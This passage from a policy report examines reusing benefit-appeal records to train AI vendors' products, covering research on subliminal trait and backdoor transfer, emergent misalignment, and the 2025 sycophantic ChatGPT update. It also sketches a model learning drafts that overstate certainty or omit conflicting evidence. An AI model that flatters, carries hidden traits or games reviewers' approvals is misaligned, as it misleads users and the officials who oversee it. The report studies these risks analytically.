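A new customer can reduce the problem by adapting the model with its own data, if it has good records. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a model for predicting deaths in hospital that researchers trained at one hospital and then fine-tuned with data from others, which limited the loss of accuracy. A small state that buys a shared product because it sees few unusual cases may not have enough good records to do this.

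When insurers share a vendor, the same patients can also be wrongly refused by all of them. Suppose three insurers each wrongly refuse 10% of valid requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of patients with valid requests would be refused by all three. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each, 10% would be refused by all three, and changing insurer wouldn't help them. Agencies also lose a way of finding errors, because a state that compares its refusals with those of neighbours using the same model will find that they match even when they are wrong.

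One vendor's choice can affect millions of people. The algorithm that used cost as a measure of need influenced the chronic care of more than 70 million Americans, according to *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*. But a shared product is also more efficient to repair. Once someone finds the error, a single update can correct it for every customer, whereas twenty separate systems might each need their own investigation.

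### Tendencies hidden in a model's output

Language models can also pick up tendencies that a person reading the training data would not notice, which is called *subliminal learning*. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a *teacher* model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait, then fine-tuned a *student*, another copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

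Gisler and colleagues tested it on something closer to official drafts. They had teachers paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and fine-tuned students on 10,000 of the rest. The students' preference for dolphins was 19 points higher, and for eagles 11 points higher, than among students of a teacher with no favourite. The effect was small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases still raised the preference by 18 points.

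A yes-or-no choice can carry a signal too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz et al., 2026), a neutral student model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A judge model instructed to love a certain animal picked the best and worst sequences, and the student then trained on these choices. The student's preference moved towards the judge's animal, and training on the reversed choices moved it away. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas. An approval or denial contains about as little information as one of these choices.

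The effect is fragile, however. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on instead of adjusting all the weights, to raise the share of answers that named wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. The effect largely disappeared when they changed the model's standing instructions between training and testing, and disappeared completely when they adjusted all the weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a stronger effect that persisted when all the weights were adjusted, but it directly manipulated the teacher model's internal workings. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reported the transfer of more complex abilities and even a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, but the results depended on the precise setup.

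A vendor comes closest to these conditions when it fine-tunes a model on drafts that the same model wrote for an agency, especially if it uses low-rank adaptation to keep the agency's training separate. Training a different company's model on the drafts matches the conditions less closely, because tendencies pass less reliably between unrelated models.

The traits in these experiments match casework much less closely, because researchers planted them on purpose. The equivalent in casework might be a tendency to refuse claims that a model developed while deployed for a client that was cutting costs. It is plausible that such a tendency could pass through benefit decisions, but none of these experiments tested this, and human corrections might weaken it.

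Letting a model choose which records to train on could create a similar problem, even without any AI-written drafts. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a model with a certain trait to pick examples from an existing preference dataset. Student models trained on those examples became more flattering or more harmful, even when they were different models from the one that picked the examples. They also developed a way to describe a hidden trait in words, and in tests on number sequences, 18 of 20 descriptions named the right animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that prevents the transfer without making the student worse at its task. Vendors could use both methods, although neither paper tested its method on casework.

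### Broad changes from narrow training

Training a model on bad answers to one kind of question can change how it answers very different questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Researchers discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

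In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health and law, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers in any field led the model to give malicious or unethical replies to some of 44 unrelated prompts, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, so checking records only for absurd decisions could miss the more harmful errors.

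The researchers then mixed good and bad answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. Signs of it inside the model appeared when only 5% of answers were wrong. In the health plan example, 47.5% of denials were wrong. If every approval was right, that makes 190 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, or 19%, which is close enough to the 25% for health answers to justify a test.

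The comparison is rough and probably overstates the danger. In the experiment, an AI wrote the wrong answers deliberately, whereas a mistaken denial more often results from a missing document or a misread rule. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if training had made the model slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned.

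Ordinary data can also dilute the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on mixtures of half harmful advice and half normal conversations, and only one became noticeably misaligned. Wang and colleagues reversed the damage from training on insecure code with just 120 correct examples. A vendor that trains on many kinds of work, and finishes with decisions that someone has checked, should therefore face less risk than one that trains only on one agency's denials. Screening the records also helps, but it does not guarantee a safe model.

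Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. One explanation is that the model already contains patterns resembling different characters, and training on bad advice strengthens a harmful one. Domingues and colleagues compared eight models and 13 training sets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways, as when one deceives users and another discriminates. A vendor that reports a single safety score after training on an agency's records could miss the kind of harm that matters most to that agency.

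### A model trained to please its users

Of these cases, the April 2025 ChatGPT update is the closest to training on an agency's records, because the feedback came from people using a real product. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated GPT-4o flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

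OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause the problem. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the changes had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. The model had done well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

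A reviewer's signature could mislead a vendor in the same way. If the vendor rewards drafts that reviewers sign without changes, the model may learn to write drafts that are easy to sign. For example, its drafts might sound more certain than the evidence justifies, or leave out a conflicting letter that would take ten minutes to read. The share of unedited drafts would rise, and both the vendor and the agency might conclude that the product had improved.

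Unlike ChatGPT's users, officials have rules to apply, a professional duty to get the answer right and, sometimes, an appeal officer who checks their work. A vendor can use this by giving more weight to appeal results and the drafts officials corrected than to the drafts they left unchanged. But if the agency measures its reviewers mainly by speed, their approvals may be no better as a training signal than a thumbs-up from a ChatGPT user.

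### Evidence that the records help

Good corrections can make models considerably better. The Yale experiment that exposed patients' details also improved a model's diagnoses, and fine-tuning on real decisions may be the only way to teach a model how an office applies its rules in practice. Models also get worse as conditions change if nobody updates them. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* reports that in simulations of sudden shifts such as the Covid-19 pandemic, retrained models predicted sepsis better than those that weren't retrained. A model used by an agency whose rules change every year also needs retraining.

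Records can also help repair unfair systems. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the cost algorithm. They could do so only because the data included signs of illness as well as cost. Overturned appeals are similarly useful because they show where an agency's usual practice conflicts with its own rules.

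*Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which giving staff access to an algorithm reduced harm to children, apparently most for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children. People had feared the opposite, since algorithms trained on past decisions can repeat past bias. The experiment tested an algorithm as an aid to staff in one setting, so it does not show that a model trained on one agency's decisions would help another.

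The dominant effect probably depends on which part of the record the vendor uses. When a reviewer deletes a reference to a repealed federal law, the correction is right for every customer to which that law applied. A decision on whether to approve a stimulator depends much more on one plan's rules, and it may never have had a second check. Vendors and agencies could settle much of the question with tests like these.

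| Question | Test | Result that would count against reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Do the records make the product more accurate? | Train one copy with the records and one without, then compare both with fresh decisions on a random sample of cases | The trained copy matches the old decisions better, but not the fresh ones |
| Does the model reinforce its own mistakes? | Have randomly chosen offices work without the software, then train separate copies on the two groups' decisions | The copy trained on assisted decisions refuses more valid requests |
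| Does the training suit other customers? | Test both copies on a second customer's cases, under that customer's rules | The trained copy does worse |
| Do customers share errors? | Compare which cases each customer's system gets wrong | The same kinds of valid request fail everywhere |
| Has the model's wider behaviour changed? | Ask both copies unrelated questions, and compare them with a third copy trained on the same cases with checked decisions | Only the copy trained on the original decisions gives harmful answers |

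The best first step is to have reviewers decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the earlier decisions. The agency can do this without the vendor's help, and several of the other tests also need these new decisions. The sample has to include approvals and denials that weren't appealed. A few hundred cases would be enough to reveal a large difference between the two copies, but rare conditions would need many more.

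Assigning offices at random gives the clearest evidence about feedback loops, but it is slow and expensive. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. An agency that already introduces software one office at a time could choose the order at random and get much of the same evidence at little extra cost.

The test on a second customer's cases is the hardest to arrange, because the vendor gains little from publishing a bad result and the second customer may not want to share its files. Without this test, a vendor can show only that an agency's records improved that agency's service.

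## Whether reuse should be allowed, and on what conditions

Even if a vendor ran those tests and showed that training on one state's appeal records reduced wrongful denials in a dozen others, the first state would still have to decide whether to allow it. Legality is only part of that decision, because a well-drafted contract or de-identifying the records can make reuse lawful without making it fair to the people in them.

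### The argument against reuse

The argument against reuse has four premises.

1. People like Dana have to deal with the agency.
2. They gave it information so that it could decide one case.
3. Training a product for other customers serves a private purpose that they never accepted.
4. Using information that someone had to hand over for such a purpose wrongs that person, even if nobody can identify them.

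If all four are true, reuse without people's permission wrongs them.

The first premise is hard to dispute for unemployment benefits. It is weaker for Medicare, since Dana could join a private Medicare Advantage plan, although that plan might well use the same vendor. Even so, compulsion doesn't rule out all reuse. Governments make people file tax returns and then compile statistics from them, and few taxpayers feel wronged. But a benefits agency needs a better reason for reuse than that claimants agreed to its terms.

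The second premise relies on the idea that information remains subject to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. Nissenbaum (2004) called this idea *contextual integrity* in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes it as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. On this view, privacy means that information moves appropriately, not that it stays secret. Nissenbaum (2019) describes each movement by five features in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, and a change in any of them can break the setting's norms.

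| Feature | Dana's claim | Training a product for other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dana | Dana |
| Sender | Dana | The agency |
| Recipient | The agency, with the vendor working for it | The vendor, working for itself |
| Type of information | Evidence about an injury and a job | The same evidence, plus the corrections and the appeal result |
| Condition of the transfer | The law requires it for a decision | The contract allows it, perhaps for a discount |

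Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity has some trouble with a vendor that reuses a file it already holds, because no information has to move. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding the use of the information as a sixth feature, and she is increasingly persuaded that the theory may need it. Without it, the theory has much the same gap as the Privacy Act.

The norms of a benefits office are also broader than the second premise suggests. Claimants probably expect auditors to check decisions and staff to learn from appeals. Nissenbaum also presumes in favor of established norms but accepts that a new practice can be better, so breaking a norm doesn't by itself make a practice wrong. She compares the old and new practices by how they affect people's interests, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. For instance, if patients fear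 where their information will go, they may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of health care. The same purpose can also count against a patient's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious disease.

By this standard, a product that helps other states avoid wrongful denials has a good defence, as long as claimants don't start leaving doctors' letters out of their files. The prediction tool for private insurers does not, because it could help insurers get away with the kind of mistake Dana's appeal corrected.

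The third premise combines two complaints. The stronger one is that building products for other customers is not part of the agency's job. The other, that the vendor profits, is weaker because the vendor also profits from repairing the agency's own system, and hardly anyone objects to that. A legislature could address the stronger complaint by accepting a particular kind of reuse on everyone's behalf after a public debate, as it can with the income tax, which nobody accepts individually. A clause in a vendor's standard terms does not have comparable authority.

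Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Its supporters can point to the Havasupai, a tribe in Arizona whose members gave blood in the 1990s for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry. Many members felt wronged by the choice of research topics, whether or not anyone could identify them. Arizona State University's governing board paid $700,000 in 2010 to settle the dispute.

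However, a state also uses Dana's case when it publishes the share of denials overturned on appeal, and it would be strange to say this wrongs Dana. The fourth premise therefore can't apply to everything derived from a record. Nissenbaum compares derived data to a food chain, in which each level depends on the one below, and asks whether the norms for the lower level are enough for the higher one. Dana has little claim over a decision threshold of 0.80, which is far removed from the appeal, but a stronger claim over a model that can repeat the doctor's letter.

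Dana might also object for a reason that has little to do with privacy, such as not wanting to help insurers refuse people with bad backs. Neither removing Dana's name nor using differential privacy answers that objection.

The argument therefore supports a presumption against reuse rather than a complete ban. It is very strong against the insurers' tool but weak against training a shared product on the fact that a section of the law is no longer in force.

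### The argument for reuse

The opposing argument is more practical.

1. Real decisions with expert corrections are scarce and make good training data.
2. Agencies can control the harms.
3. A ban leaves public services with worse tools and favours companies that already hold similar data.

If so, agencies should allow reuse under suitable controls.

The records are certainly scarce, since companies pay contractors for similar material. It is less certain that they would be useful to other customers, because many unappealed denials may be wrong and the next agency may have different rules. An agency could instead pay experienced reviewers to decide invented cases, or ask people whose appeals are over to volunteer their files. Both options would cost more than using records the vendor already has, but they would avoid using data from people who had no choice about providing it.

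An agency's ability to control the harms depends largely on who runs the computers used for training. If the vendor trains on its own network, the agency has to rely on imperfect data-cleaning software and the vendor's assurances. If the agency runs the computers, it can log which files the vendor's engineers open and test the model before releasing it. Even then, only a contract or a law can limit what the vendor's customers do with the model.

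The claim that a ban would make tools worse is partly right. A large state might lose little, because the vendor could still improve the state's own copy of the model, but a small state with few unusual cases to train on would lose more. A state can also keep its own records private and still buy a product improved with other states' records, but if every state does this, none of them gets the improvement. That is a good reason for states to agree on a common rule instead of each deciding alone.

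A ban would indeed preserve the lead of a company that has already trained on insurers' decisions. But allowing only the current vendor to reuse the records gives that vendor a new lead, which it can exploit at contract renewal, as in the bidding example. If the concern is that a few companies hold all the data, every qualified developer should be able to apply for access on the same terms.

### Who should share in the gain

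Someone who accepts reuse may still think the vendor should pay for it, since taxpayers funded the reviewers and claimants supplied the facts. Whether the vendor should pay is a separate question from whether reuse should be permitted, because even a generous payment gives Dana no say, and the state can still get a bad deal from reuse that wrongs nobody.

It isn't obvious who should receive the money either. A lower contract price benefits taxpayers, not claimants. Paying claimants directly seems fairer, but if records from 200,000 cases are worth $3 million, each person would get $15 before the cost of sending it.

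A lower price is the simplest arrangement, but the state gets a good discount only if several capable vendors compete. Under a royalty, the state would benefit if the product sold unexpectedly well. A 2% royalty on a product with $50 million in annual sales would bring in $1 million a year. But the vendor would control the sales figures and could dispute how much of the product's success came from one state's records. The state would also earn money from sales to insurers whose use of the product it ought to oppose.

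A free licence to use the resulting model benefits an agency only if the agency needs the model. The University of Chicago accepted such a licence from Google. A free licence can also make an agency more dependent on the vendor if updates and support cost money.

Public ownership would give the state the most control. The state could pay the vendor to train a low-rank add-on on state records, own the add-on, and license it to other states but not to insurers. However, it would have to pay for new training whenever the vendor retired the base model. Few agencies have staff who could manage this arrangement. A health plan would have another reason to consider ownership, because a discount or royalty from the vendor might count as payment for patients' records under HIPAA.

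### What people say about sharing their data

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, surveyed 3,513 UK residents and reported in 2025 that 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing their data with private companies to train AI. That figure is high enough that an agency shouldn't assume claimants would agree, although people can be concerned about the sharing without opposing it.

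An older survey of about 2,000 British adults gave a more favourable result. Ipsos MORI reported it in 2016 for the Wellcome Trust, a health research charity. It found that 61% would rather let commercial organisations use health data for research than lose the possible benefits to society, while 25% would rather lose the benefits. Participants in the accompanying discussion groups were much warier of insurers and marketing companies.

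The different wording probably explains much of the gap, since the Wellcome question mentioned research and benefits. In experiments by Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin, people's judgments depended on all five features of an information transfer. When a description leaves some of them out, people may fill in the missing details differently and in effect answer different questions.

Neither survey covered corrected decisions from an AI system. An agency could ask claimants a more specific question: "Should the company that runs our appeals software be allowed to train a product for other states on your file and its corrections, with your name removed?" It could then ask about the same product trained without the doctor's letter, and about a product for insurers. The answers would show what claimants expect, which matters under Europe's compatibility test, but they wouldn't settle whether a majority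 may accept a reuse on behalf of people who object.

### Consent from the agency

An agency can require the vendor to ask permission before each reuse. The White House memo on buying AI requires this for training but doesn't set out how agencies should decide. A sound procedure would start with a written request that names the records, the model to be trained, the customers who would get that model, and the date by which the vendor must delete its copy of the records. Someone outside the purchasing office should assess the request, because purchasing staff may be tempted to approve it in exchange for a discount. The agency would then publish its decision and reasons.

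The agency could also approve part of a request, such as the deleted reference to a repealed law, and refuse the doctor's letter and the appeal.

This procedure partly addresses the complaint that a company set the purpose, because a public body has to approve that purpose and defend the decision openly. But Dana still has no say, and the current vendor may still be the only company with access. The agency's consent doesn't replace any other legal authority the reuse needs.

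### Letting individuals opt out

With an opt-out, the agency tells claimants about a planned reuse and leaves out the records of anyone who objects. Officials who decide claims shouldn't be able to see who has opted out, or people may fear that objecting will count against them. The agency must also remove objectors' records before it strips out names, because it may not be able to find those records afterwards. England's national opt-out for health data doesn't apply to data that count as anonymous.

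Many people will never notice the offer, so their silence is weak evidence that they agree. Clearer notices would help only a little. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that notice and consent has a deeper flaw, because it assumes people can understand everything relevant at the moment they choose. Dana would have to guess who might buy the vendor's product in three years. Asking people to opt in would produce better evidence of agreement but far fewer records.

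Opt-outs can also distort the data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 appeals involve mental illness, and 40% of the claimants in those appeals opt out, compared with 5% of the others. The vendor is left with 915 appeals, 60 of which involve mental illness, so the share involving mental illness falls from 10% to 6.6%. The product may then serve claimants with mental illness worse, including the ones who allowed the reuse.

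An opt-out gives a say to people who know about it and use it. It does little to prevent harm to others, because if a thousand claimants opt out, the vendor can still build the insurers' tool from everyone else's records.

### The European Health Data Space

Under the European Health Data Space (EHDS), a *health data access body* decides who may reuse health data, rather than the agency or the vendor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which created the EHDS, requires organisations that hold health data to make them available for approved secondary uses. Each country must set up at least one access body.

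The definitions reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025) include some bodies that pay for care, and these bodies must supply data that include reimbursement claims. A European counterpart of Medicare would therefore probably have to make many of its case records available, but an unemployment office probably would not, because it is outside the health and care sectors.

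DG SANTE's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026), unofficial guidance from the European Commission's health department, explains that the duty to make records available falls on the controller, not on a processor working for it. A vendor that became a controller by reusing records to develop its own health products might therefore have to make those records available to rivals.

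The regulation allows the data to be used to train, test and evaluate algorithms as part of scientific research. The research must contribute to public health or the assessment of health technology, or ensure high standards in care, medicines or devices, and it must aim to benefit people such as patients, health professionals and health administrators. DG SANTE confirms that companies can qualify. The regulation forbids using the data to advertise, develop harmful products, make decisions that harm people, exclude people from insurance or change their premiums.

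The insurers' tool would almost certainly fail these tests. Software that reviews requests for treatment is a harder case, because it might improve the quality of care and help administrators but also recommends refusals. The ban on harmful decisions covers decisions about people based on "their" data, so a vendor could argue that it doesn't apply to a model trained on Dana's file and used to refuse somebody else. The regulation's preamble weakens that argument by including the automation of individual decisions among the uses to prohibit.

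An applicant for a data permit must describe the data it wants, the intended use, the expected benefit and its safeguards. The access body normally has three months to decide, the data holder then has three months to supply the data, and the access body has two more months to make the data available. An ordinary application could therefore take eight months, or 14 with the extensions the regulation allows. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be renewed once. The access body must publish each permit or refusal with its reasons.

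A permit for a company covers existing data. DG SANTE says that only public bodies can get a permit that includes regular updates, so a vendor that wanted to retrain its product on new decisions every quarter would need a new permit each time. This rule suits a defined research project much better than routine product development.

Named members of the vendor's staff work on the records inside a *secure processing environment*, a closed computer system that logs what they do, and the vendor never receives a copy. The records must be anonymous if anonymous records are enough for the purpose. Otherwise the vendor can use coded records, and the access body or a trusted third party keeps the key that links the codes to people.

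The access body checks everything users want to download and may release only non-personal data. A model that could repeat Dana's medical notes would have to stay inside. The regulation doesn't specify how to test a model for this, so access bodies will face the same technical problems as data protection regulators. Access bodies can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for taking personal data out, trying to identify people or using the data for a forbidden purpose.

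**Opting out.** People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds. The choice affects only permits issued afterwards. In DG SANTE's example, someone opts out ten days after the access body issues a permit, and their data stay in that project so that other researchers can reproduce its results. The opt-out also doesn't apply if neither the data holder nor the access body can tell which record is theirs. Countries may override it for certain public bodies, including for important research in the public interest, but not for a company developing its own product.

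**Sharing the benefits.** The European Union's health data regulation favours open access over payment. Fees must be proportionate to the cost of making the data available, so a health plan can't charge a royalty or sell access to the highest bidder. Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing their work on the data, although the regulation doesn't clearly require them to publish a trained model. The preamble describes products "at affordable and fair prices" as a hoped-for result, but the rules on permits don't limit what a vendor may charge. The preamble also says that data holders should get corrected or improved versions of their data sets free of charge.

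The EHDS answers the objection about competition better than agency consent or an individual opt-out, because a vendor's rivals can apply for the same records. It also removes the agency's temptation to trade records for a discount. But it doesn't require Dana's permission, and its fee rules will disappoint anyone who thinks the public should profit from its records.

None of this is running yet, because most of the rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029, and those for genetic data, clinical trials and some other categories from March 2031. In August, datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's data portal, still gave 2029 as the start for much of the system. The Commission published draft technical rules for the cross-border network in September, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026).

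The EHDS also has a large gap for vendors that already work for an agency. Article 1(8), in EU Monitor's copy, does not affect access to health data that organisations agree on by contract. A health plan could therefore let its vendor train on its records without a permit, a secure environment or the EHDS opt-out, as long as the arrangement satisfied the GDPR. A plan that wants the same protection for its patients can require in its contract that the vendor apply for a permit like any other company.
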